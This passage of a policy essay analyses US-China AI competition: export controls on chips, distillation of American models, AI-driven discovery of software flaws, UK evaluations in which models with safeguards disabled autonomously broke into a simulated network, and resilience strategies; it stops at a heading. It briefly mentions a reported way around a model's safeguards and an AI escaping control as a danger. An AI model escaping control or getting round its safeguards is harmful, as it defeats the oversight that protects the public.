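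| What the leader shares | What the recipient gets | Can the leader take it back? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | Cash, medicines or other products of AI | Only by stopping future payments | The recipient stays dependent and may not feel any safer |
| **Access** | Use of a model that the leader runs | Yes, at once | The recipient may misuse the model or copy its abilities |
| **Models** | The weights themselves | No | Retraining can remove safeguards, and thieves have another target |
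| **Means of production** | Chips, chipmaking machines and know-how | Partly, by withholding repairs and replacements | The recipient can build systems that the leader never sees |

The technology that is safest to share does the least to reassure a rival. Access to an American model might make Chinese companies richer, but the US government could quickly cut it off, most likely in a crisis. Stafford and Trager mention access as another way to compensate a laggard, but it seems to have the same weakness as cash, because the leader keeps its knowledge and can pull further ahead. Sharing chips and know-how would do much more to reduce the shift in power that a rival fears, but it would also help the rival if it broke the agreement. Methods for keeping AI safe may be an exception, since each side gains if the other's systems stay under control.

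Sharing benefits such as money or medicines can still help by narrowing the gap between first and second place, which drives the race in RAND's model. But it eases only fears about wealth, and would do little to reassure a government that is afraid of losing its nuclear deterrent.

### When access becomes copying

It is hard to give a company access to a model without also giving it some of the model's capabilities, because the company can train its own model on the stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

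In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

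The dispute matters for any sharing pact because a laggard that can distil the leader's models gets some of the leader's discoveries without promising anything in return. It can also do its own research, which the pact would have ruled out. This makes the leader's offer to share less valuable, and the leader may respond by restricting access, as American developers already do for some models with strong hacking skills. Each such restriction also leaves less for ordinary benefit sharing.

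Secrecy may not preserve the leader's advantage either. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its extreme security. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this that rival AI teams would stay close behind even a project that well protected. If he is right, a rival will get some of what the leader withholds anyway, and the leader will receive no gratitude or concessions in return.

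### What Washington allows and what Beijing buys

Washington mostly withholds the most advanced chips from China. The Biden administration began requiring licences for their sale there in 2022. President Trump partly reversed this after meeting Xi Jinping in October 2025. That December, he announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

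The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Officials now consider licences to export the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case, where they previously refused nearly all of them. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

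Shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. If Americans bought 100,000 H200s, Chinese customers could buy 50,000, or a third of the combined total. The cap is less restrictive if China mainly wants a chip that Americans bought in large numbers in earlier years. But Americans can also buy newer chips that the rule does not open to China, so a third of the H200s would give China much less than a third of the combined computing power.

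The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200 chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explanation that it was no longer shipping them. The Chinese government had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, roughly the number in the smallest cluster that satellites can detect.

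Meanwhile, Washington was restricting Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, which they can rent in foreign data centres when they can't import them. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that the licence requirement applies to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries wherever they operate, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Under a rule of 19 November, exporters also need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is roughly the processing power of 760 H200s, and linked sites count together. Existing data centres above it have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote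 Access* (2026). The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that traders there will pass chips on to China. Many American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement.

The Senate Banking Committee took up enforcement on 3 December, when it questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled into China and about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. "Our national security was jeopardized," the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said in his opening statement (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that companies renting out its chips would have to use a tool to verify their users' identities and locations (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress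 hearings*, 2026).

### The case for withholding chips

A country with more computing power can train larger models, serve more users and run more experiments. Those experiments lead to better methods, so an early advantage may grow. Supporters of export controls want the United States to keep that advantage. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

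Export controls may help preserve deterrence in two ways. They make it harder for China to develop AI that could find American submarines or disable American command networks. They also let the United States slow a rival's project by refusing to sell it chips, an ordinary act of government, instead of resorting to sabotage or missile strikes that could start a war. This makes controls attractive to a state that worries about a rival's superintelligence but doesn't want to rely on MAIM.

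The benefit of chip export controls for deterrence is easy to exaggerate. Neither China nor the United States needs the best AI to retaliate with nuclear weapons, at least while submarines remain so hard to find. Only the United States and its partners can slow a rival by refusing to sell advanced AI chips. China can't respond in kind, so it may rely more on the cruder methods it has.

Controls can also keep chips from dangerous groups. A terrorist organisation has little chance of making an advanced chip, and licences that require sellers to know their customers make it harder to buy thousands. But a group that steals a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it, so protecting the weights matters more against that danger. The November rule removed a special licence category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025,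 so controls on weights loosened while controls on chips tightened.

### The case for selling them

Huang argues that export controls give Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, a protected market to grow in, and that licensed sales preserve American influence. He has an obvious interest in selling chips, and Amodei has one in limiting Chinese competitors' computing power, but either could still be right.

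Export controls may lead China to become self-sufficient in chips sooner, and how much this matters depends partly on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose China could make its own advanced chips in ten years if it kept buying American ones, and in seven if it could not. Controls would then hold China back for seven years, but the United States would lose the influence it could have had as a supplier for the three years after that. If superintelligence arrived in five years, the controls would still be working when they mattered most, whereas if it arrived in nine, they would have stopped working two years earlier and China would no longer need American chips. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have more reason to favour controls.

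This year's events complicate Huang's argument. Washington offered the H200, but Beijing held back most of the shipments to protect its own industry. Selling chips can't keep China dependent if China declines to buy them. Beijing may well have learned from four years of changing American rules not to rely on a foreign supplier, but if so, much of the harm has already happened, and looser controls would not quickly reverse it.

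Selling chips to China takes customers away from Huawei, while selling it chipmaking machines helps it do without Nvidia. A government that wanted to keep China dependent on foreign chips would therefore sell the chips and withhold the machines. A government that expected superintelligence soon and wanted to delay it as long as possible would withhold both.

Rivals also infer American intentions from the controls, and the official explanations make those intentions look more threatening. Even in the January rule, which loosened the controls, the stated aim of the conditions is to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". A Chinese planner can read this as a plain statement that China must stay second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence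 Technology* (2026) calls ordinary AI hardware "super intelligence" chips. The term may only reflect political fashion, but it is an unfortunate choice for a government that wants rivals to believe it is not racing for superintelligence.

An American government would restrict chip exports to China whether it feared China or wanted to dominate it, so the restrictions alone are weak evidence of aggression. Beijing would learn more if Washington explained what would lead it to lift them. If Washington tied a control to a condition that China could meet, such as allowing inspectors to track exported chips, it would be giving the kind of assurance that Schelling thought every threat needed. A control meant to keep the United States permanently ahead gives China no reward for good behaviour.

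In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is far enough ahead loses interest in any bargain. The more the controls succeed, the wider the gap becomes, so they could strengthen Washington's negotiating position while removing its reason to negotiate. Negotiators who intend to trade the controls for limits on dangerous research should probably do so while the race is still fairly close.

### China's stake in Taiwan's factories

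A war over Taiwan could destroy TSMC's factories or cut them off, which would hurt every country that buys advanced chips from them. If China relies on those factories, it has one more reason not to start such a war. That reason is weaker if Washington has cut China off from the best chips, or if China has learned to make its own.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the United States would lose 90 units and China 50 if a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories while both were customers. China would gain 40 relative to the United States. If export controls had already reduced China's purchases so that it would lose only 10, its relative gain would be 80. Destroying Taiwan's chip industry would then work much like sabotage under MAIM, halting American AI for months or years while doing less harm to China's.

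The effect is probably small next to the other risks China would face in such a war, including nuclear escalation and the loss of foreign trade. TSMC also makes chips for ordinary products that AI controls don't cover, so China would keep some interest in the factories. China also couldn't expect to capture a working industry, since the factories depend on foreign machines and parts. But the stakes of AI are rising, and a Chinese government that believed America was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might give the factories more weight than it does now. Beijing's own limits on H200 imports add to this danger, so American policy causes only part of it.

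The United States could make itself less vulnerable to the loss of Taiwan's chip factories by making more chips at home. China would then gain less from destroying those factories. Taiwan would also have reason to wonder whether the United States would still defend it once Americans no longer needed its chips.

### Sharing with allies

Technology can reassure an ally for the same reasons it alarms a rival. An ally that can rely on American chips and models has less need to develop its own or buy from China. Stafford and Trager observe that small countries under an American nuclear guarantee can give up technologies that a major power would not. American AI could become part of a similar guarantee.

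Export controls that favour close allies have to exclude some countries, and those that narrowly miss out take offence. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 divided the world into a small group of close allies with almost no restrictions, a group under arms embargoes, and a large group in between that included members of NATO (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, Turkel argues that controls should constrain adversaries and not allies, and gives the unhappiness of Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania as an example. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, in the same document that imposed new licences on Singapore and Brazil.

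Some partners have since moved closer to Washington. Israel and Qatar joined an American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January, and Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) treats this as a success that decades of ordinary diplomacy had not achieved. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards that would keep even these partners from overtaking the United States in computing power. Hatz reports the criticism that a club of advanced states tends to divide the world into ranks, as the nuclear treaty did.

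For China, data centres that American companies build abroad add to the computing power on the other side. Suppose the United States has 60 units of computing power, China has 20, and American companies build 20 more in the Gulf. The host countries see a secure supply and a reason for Washington to protect them. But a planner in Beijing has to assume that Washington could take over those data centres in a crisis, and so sees the American advantage grow from 3:1 to 4:1. Promises that the sites are for civilian use would not reassure Beijing much, because the same chips could serve military projects the next day.

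O'Keefe leaves open whether China could eventually join Chips for Peace. The possibility of joining would make the club look less like an alliance against China, but China would probably reject membership that required accepting permanent second place, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. Until the November rule, Chinese companies could rent computing power in some shared foreign data centres, which gave Beijing at least a small interest in their survival. Now that large-scale rental needs an American licence, a data centre in the Gulf is more valuable to Washington as a way of controlling who uses American technology, and Beijing has less reason to mind if someone destroys it.

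## AI that both repairs and attacks software

The same AI model can repair software and attack it, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards both fixing the flaw and attacking everyone who uses the program. A missile and the interceptor meant to stop it, by contrast, are different machines. Jervis hoped that rivals could sometimes tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. To do that with AI that finds software flaws, they would have to know what the finder did with a flaw, which is usually secret.

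### To fix a flaw or to keep it

A government that discovers a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, which then releases a fix. The fix protects hospitals and banks in both its own country and rival countries, because they run the same software. The government can instead keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on rivals or attack them, but this leaves its own country vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw.

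American officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide, case by case, whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. Under rules published in 2017, a board drawn from intelligence agencies and civilian departments considers how widely people use the software, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and how useful it is for spying. The board reviews the flaws it has kept secret every year. Britain has a similar process that favours telling the maker by default. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, so its government may learn of a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

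Secret attack tools can also leak. The US National Security Agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before hackers published its attack tool in 2017. North Korea then used the tool in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

### How AI changes the sum

Suppose a government keeps a software flaw secret, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that someone else finds it. The flaw then stays secret for about ten years on average. If AI raises the yearly chance to 50 per cent, the average falls to about two years.

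These figures are illustrative, but 10 per cent is about right for the period before AI could do this work. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of more than 200 such flaws, estimated that outsiders would find about 6 per cent of a secret stockpile within a year. It also found that the average flaw stayed secret for about seven years, which would mean a chance of about 14 per cent of becoming public each year. Few people then had the skill to find such flaws, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

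The effect on a government's decision is easy to work out. Let V be what a secret flaw is worth to the government each year, L the loss its own country would suffer if an attacker found the flaw too, and r the yearly chance of that happening. Keeping the flaw pays only if

V > rL.

If V is 10 and L is 50, the expected loss is 5 a year when r is 10 per cent and 25 a year when r is 50 per cent. The government should keep the flaw secret in the first case and report it in the second. The threshold is an r of 20 per cent, where the expected loss equals V.

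For software that only a rival uses, L is close to zero, so the government has reason to keep the flaw secret no matter how quickly others might find it. China has been replacing foreign software in its government offices with Chinese products. This protects those offices from flaws in American software, but it also leaves the US government with no defensive reason to help repair the Chinese replacements.

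Faster rediscovery wouldn't necessarily disarm anyone, because a model that can find a rival's secret flaws in months can also find new ones to replace those its owner loses. A government might keep each flaw for a shorter time, or stop storing them and search only when it needs one.

The speed of rediscovery also depends on how many others have comparable models. Pruet and colleagues point out that a clever enough person or AI can work out a technical secret without any spying. The British intelligence agency GCHQ invented public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, and kept it secret for years before others described it openly. By this spring, more than one company could do advanced work on software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, concluded from testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that the recent gains were not confined to one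 model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

If only the best model can find a flaw, a government can keep that flaw secret with unusually little risk that others will discover it before their models catch up. Governments therefore have the most to gain from hoarding such flaws during the months when the developer restricts access to its model.

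*After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that AI will find so many software flaws that the American process for deciding whether to keep them secret must change. A board that could review 100 flaws a month would need more than four years to get through 5,000. Private companies may also leave the board less to decide, since a company that finds a flaw can report it directly to the software's maker.

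### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announcement (7 April 2026) reported that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

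Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could repair their products before others had similar models. It also promised up to $100 million worth of free use.

The named partners are all American, but people around the world use their software. Linux runs most of the world's servers, so a repair to Linux protects Chinese servers as soon as their owners install it. The project therefore gave China some protection without requiring the US government to trust the Chinese government.

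For flaws that had no fix yet, Anthropic published a coded fingerprint of the details, so that it can later prove what it knew in April without helping attackers in the meantime. But it can't use the fingerprints to prove that it reported everything it found. Anthropic also disclosed that it had been discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials, and called those capabilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether the US government had kept some of the flaws for itself. Nothing in the announcement suggests that it had, but the official has no way to check.

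Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the model heightened high-level concern about AI in both China and the United States.

### More reports than repairs

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, more than 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos*. By November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about 4 per cent of the total, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

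Some projects fix flaws much faster. Linux's developers fixed more than a thousand in October alone, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in a speech (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who have to check each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source organisations and offered $100 million in free use of the model. If repair is the bottleneck, the donation looks too small, though partners can also use the model to write fixes.

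A reported flaw is still dangerous until it is fixed, and a list of thousands would be worth stealing. Researchers who report a flaw usually set a deadline after which they publish the details, partly to press the maker to fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). If the chance of rediscovery is 10 per cent a year, going from 60 to 30 days makes little difference, cutting the chance that someone else finds the flaw before publication from 1.7 to 0.9 per cent. If it is 50 per cent a year, the shorter deadline cuts that chance from 11 to 5.5 per cent. But when a maker misses the deadline, anyone can use the published details to attack its users, so short deadlines make sense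 only if repairs speed up too.

Governments and companies are trying to organise the reporting and repair of software flaws. OpenAI has proposed a five-stage plan in which the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). The US government has a coordination programme called Gold Eagle. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said its promises were overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to repair first. A foreign company may be slow to report flaws to a government that also keeps some to use in attacks.

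So far attackers have mostly not relied on secret flaws. In September, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, although a senior official at Britain's cyber agency warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but none of the weaknesses involved were new, and attackers were often using cheap models that anyone can download (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Ending government hoarding of secret flaws would have done little to stop these attacks, whereas faster fixes, and users who installed them, would have done more.

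### What the British tests measured

In April Mythos Preview became the first model to break into the UK institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The institute spent the next five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, and Britain's cyber agency reviewed its design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results that the institute published on 1 December.

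| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | None | – | – |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer models worked without human help. They also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

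The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the attacker a head start and that no security team was watching the network. In a real company, someone might notice an intruder who needed 15 hours. All the runs targeted a single network, so they can't show how often the models would succeed elsewhere.

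However, these conditions don't explain the progress from one model to the next, because GPT-5.6 Sol also had its safeguards off and failed every time. The improvement was smaller in a separate test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

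Defenders can use the same ability. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using advanced models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several. At a few hundred dollars a run, a company could afford to attack its own network every month if a developer trusted it with a model that would carry out the attacks.

The results also matter for mutual sabotage. If such a model could do to an AI developer's network what it did to Zero Energy, a rival's cyberattack would take fewer resources and be more likely to succeed. But the leading developers have the best models first, so they can search their own networks for flaws before a rival does. The leader's networks might therefore become harder to break into, while those of a country several months behind become easier.

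### The June withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models at the time. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to tell its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The government had previously used the same kind of letter to block chip sales to China.

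The two sides disagreed about the danger. The government had learned, reportedly from Amazon, of a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that this method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a handful of minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

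If Anthropic was right, the order did little to hinder attackers and took a good repair tool away from defenders. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. If Sacks was right, a short interruption was justified to keep a weapon out of circulation. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the evidence they would need would also be useful to attackers.

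Two weeks later, major American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees, were the first to regain access to Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Both models were available again by 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

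The order applied to foreigners in general, so it treated allies no better than rivals. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) cites an industry source who said customers abroad would now find it harder to commit to American AI. Axios also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order, was soon leading talks alongside the G7 summit about expanding access to advanced models. An ally that relied on such a model for its defences would have to consider how quickly access had ended.

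### Who should get early access

The makers of widely used software have the strongest claim to early access, because their repairs protect everyone who uses it. But every country also has its own networks and programs that no foreign company will repair. The country needs either the model itself to find weaknesses in them or someone willing to report what the model finds.

Suppose the United States, its allies and China each have 100 serious weaknesses of this kind, and early access to the model lets a country repair 60 of them. If only the United States gets access, it has 40 weaknesses left while the others still have 100 each. If its allies get access too, they also drop to 40, and attackers can no longer use those allies as an easy route into networks they share with the United States. But China then faces a group of countries that are better protected than it is and can use the model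 to search for its 100 weaknesses. Extending access to allies is probably still worthwhile, since it protects so many people.

If China also gets the model, it can repair 60 of its own weaknesses and has less to fear. It can also search for the 40 that remain in each of the other countries. Safeguards could block some of these searches, but the dispute in June was about whether such safeguards work. China might not accept the offer, because the model runs on American servers. Its engineers would have to send their code to an American company, and Beijing would have to assume that American intelligence might read it.

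Restricting access to AI that can repair and attack software only delays its spread, so waiting is no solution either. Steffenson writes in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit* that Glasswing "may buy time" but will not change the underlying contest. If software makers keep repairing flaws as slowly as they have since April, they will waste much of that time.

The United States could instead keep the model to itself and report some of the flaws it finds in Chinese software, starting with hospitals and other civilian services. This would help China defend itself without giving it a tool for attack, although the reports would reveal something about what the model can do. Beijing would also have reason to suspect that Washington was holding back the most useful flaws, and public remarks by Americans could add to that suspicion. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat quoted by Chow,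 favours talks with China on AI partly because they help Americans understand Chinese vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them.

Even so, reporting flaws would give China a stronger assurance than a promise. The United States would give up flaws that it has no defensive reason to reveal. Once China had repaired them, no later president could exploit them, though one could order a search for new ones.

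## Building resilience and defences that threaten no one

A country that repairs its hospitals' software becomes harder to hurt without becoming more dangerous to anyone else. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that most ways of protecting an AI industry also add little offensive power. He makes a similar point about resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack or accident and recover afterwards.

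A protective measure is compatible with the other approaches if it makes its owner safer, leaves the rival's deterrent intact, reveals little that would help an attacker, and remains worth doing even if the rival does not reciprocate. The last condition matters because the owner of a defence usually pays for it before knowing whether an attack will come. A government can also start on such a measure without waiting for negotiations.

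Even making the owner safer is harder than it looks. Attackers can choose among many targets, from power lines to individual researchers, and Mueller notes that defending some of them may be worth little if others stay exposed. A low chance of success also doesn't deter attackers who can try for little money. A cyberattack with a 2 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100 times its cost is still worth attempting.

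### AGI Rideout

Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised MAIM together in RAND's 2025 commentary, and each has since helped to develop an alternative. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) set out Mueller's in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In nuclear strategy, "riding out" an attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to ride out the arrival of AGI in a similar way, avoiding disaster however development goes and keeping as many options open as possible. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter the new military capabilities that rivals gain from AI.

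An unsigned and fairly critical review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists more specific measures, including hardening and dispersing infrastructure, adding spare capacity and protecting key staff. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would help develop countermeasures quickly, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous uses of AI by rivals.

AGI Rideout proposes neither winning the race nor slowing it down. According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller think a strategy of winning depends on too many assumptions holding at once: that the United States reaches AGI first, benefits from it quickly and keeps its monopoly, that rivals refrain from attacking, and that society copes with the disruption. If each assumption were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five holding would be about a third.

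The strategy also differs from MAIM in what a government has to detect. Under MAIM, it must recognise that a rival's project is about to cross a line, while under Rideout it must recognise a new military threat and find a way to counter it. One objection in the review is that this still requires good intelligence about software that leaves few visible traces. That is true, but a government that misreads a rival under Rideout may waste money on a countermeasure it didn't need, whereas under MAIM it may bomb a harmless data centre.

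A more serious objection in the review is that Beijing could interpret hardening and dispersal, which MAIM's supporters want states to avoid, as preparation for dominance. The countermeasures could also alarm rivals, since a state might answer a rival's new missile with a missile defence that also weakens the rival's ability to retaliate. Rideout as a whole therefore doesn't pass the test, though many of its parts may.

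### Mazarr's resilient equilibrium

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than others. Even a brilliant AI would need years to turn some discoveries into products, because people would have to check the discoveries and build factories. He therefore thinks a sudden bid for total power is less likely than a growing series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist's new pathogen, an attack on the power grid or an AI that escapes control. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little about most of these.

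His proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. First, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. Second, the United States would gather much more intelligence on foreign AI, on accidents and on who is responsible for attacks. Third, it would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. The fourth and most important part is resilience. For the AI industry, this means concealing, dispersing, defending and hardening sites, and building spare capacity. For the rest of society, it means much stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, public training, disaster recovery, and practice at running essential services when some systems have failed.

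Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Peace held because neither side could get away with a first strike, while MAIM makes first strikes a routine policy tool. He wants both countries to keep many ways to retaliate, so that neither could expect to escape punishment for an attack.

Two parts of Mazarr's plan conflict. If both countries hide their AI sites well, neither will get the detailed knowledge of the other's progress that he wants. Dispersing the sites without hiding them would cause less trouble, because a rival could still count them even if it couldn't destroy them all. The promise not to attack is also weak by itself, as he admits, because the two governments trust each other too little.

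The plan depends heavily on gradual progress, but the jump between models in the British cyber tests shows that a particular ability can arrive suddenly. This fits the uneven progress Mazarr expects, and a single ability is still far from total dominance. But if that ability were finding submarines or disabling command networks, AI's weakness in other fields, such as biology, might not reassure a rival.

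### What resilience is worth without a rival

Resilience does best on the last condition of the test, because countries need it even if nobody attacks them. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly linked, because people can't foresee how small failures will combine. AI agents make this worse by acting quickly inside already complex systems.

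Jackson concludes that a country could reach advanced AI after a rival and still do better in the long run. Suppose two countries each gain benefits worth 100 a year from it, and the first starts two years earlier. If accidents and misuse reduce those benefits by 40 a year in the first country and by 20 in the second, which is more resilient, the second catches up in total net benefits eight years after the first began. This assumes that the first country doesn't use its two years to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so a government that fears this will not find the argument reassuring. But the argument does give a government a reason to invest in resilience without waiting for anyone else.

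Officials may find the case for resilience persuasive once they think through a crisis. In a RAND exercise about a "robot insurgency", reported by Predd and colleagues, participants prioritised faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared in advance. Companies may be harder to convince. Spare capacity makes a business less efficient, and Mueller expects private firms to resist paying for it if they don't see the need. Governments would probably have to require spare capacity or share its cost.

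### Five measures put to the test

#### Backup power and communications

A hospital with its own generator can survive a cyberattack on the grid or a storm. Backups work best when they don't share a weakness. If two power supplies each have a 5 per cent chance of failing in a crisis, and they fail independently, both fail only once in 400 crises. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that one attack disables both, the risk of losing all power is about nine times as high. Two supplies controlled by the same software may therefore be much less safe than two independent ones.

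Backup communications for military commanders are especially useful, because they let a country wait for reliable information before retaliating. They also leave the rival's nuclear weapons as effective as before. A government can safely publish general advice on backups but should keep the layout of particular sites secret. The main doubt is whether backups weaken a rival's ability to retaliate by means short of nuclear war, since they reduce the damage it could do by attacking the grid.

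#### Defences against pandemics

Broad defences against disease come closest to threatening no one. They include testing sewage for new pathogens, cleaning indoor air, stockpiling good masks, and maintaining factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, measures that cut transmission by more than 60 per cent make an outbreak shrink. Clean air and masks help even before anyone identifies the pathogen, whether it came from nature, a laboratory accident or a terrorist attack.

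The United States and China have both renounced biological weapons by treaty, so neither officially relies on disease to deter the other. Narrow defences arouse more suspicion than broad ones. A state that secretly vaccinated its army against one rare disease could be preparing to spread it, and research that creates dangerous pathogens to study them looks much like weapons research. A state can avoid most of this suspicion by favouring defences that work against many diseases and offering them to everyone.

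#### Nuclear forces that survive

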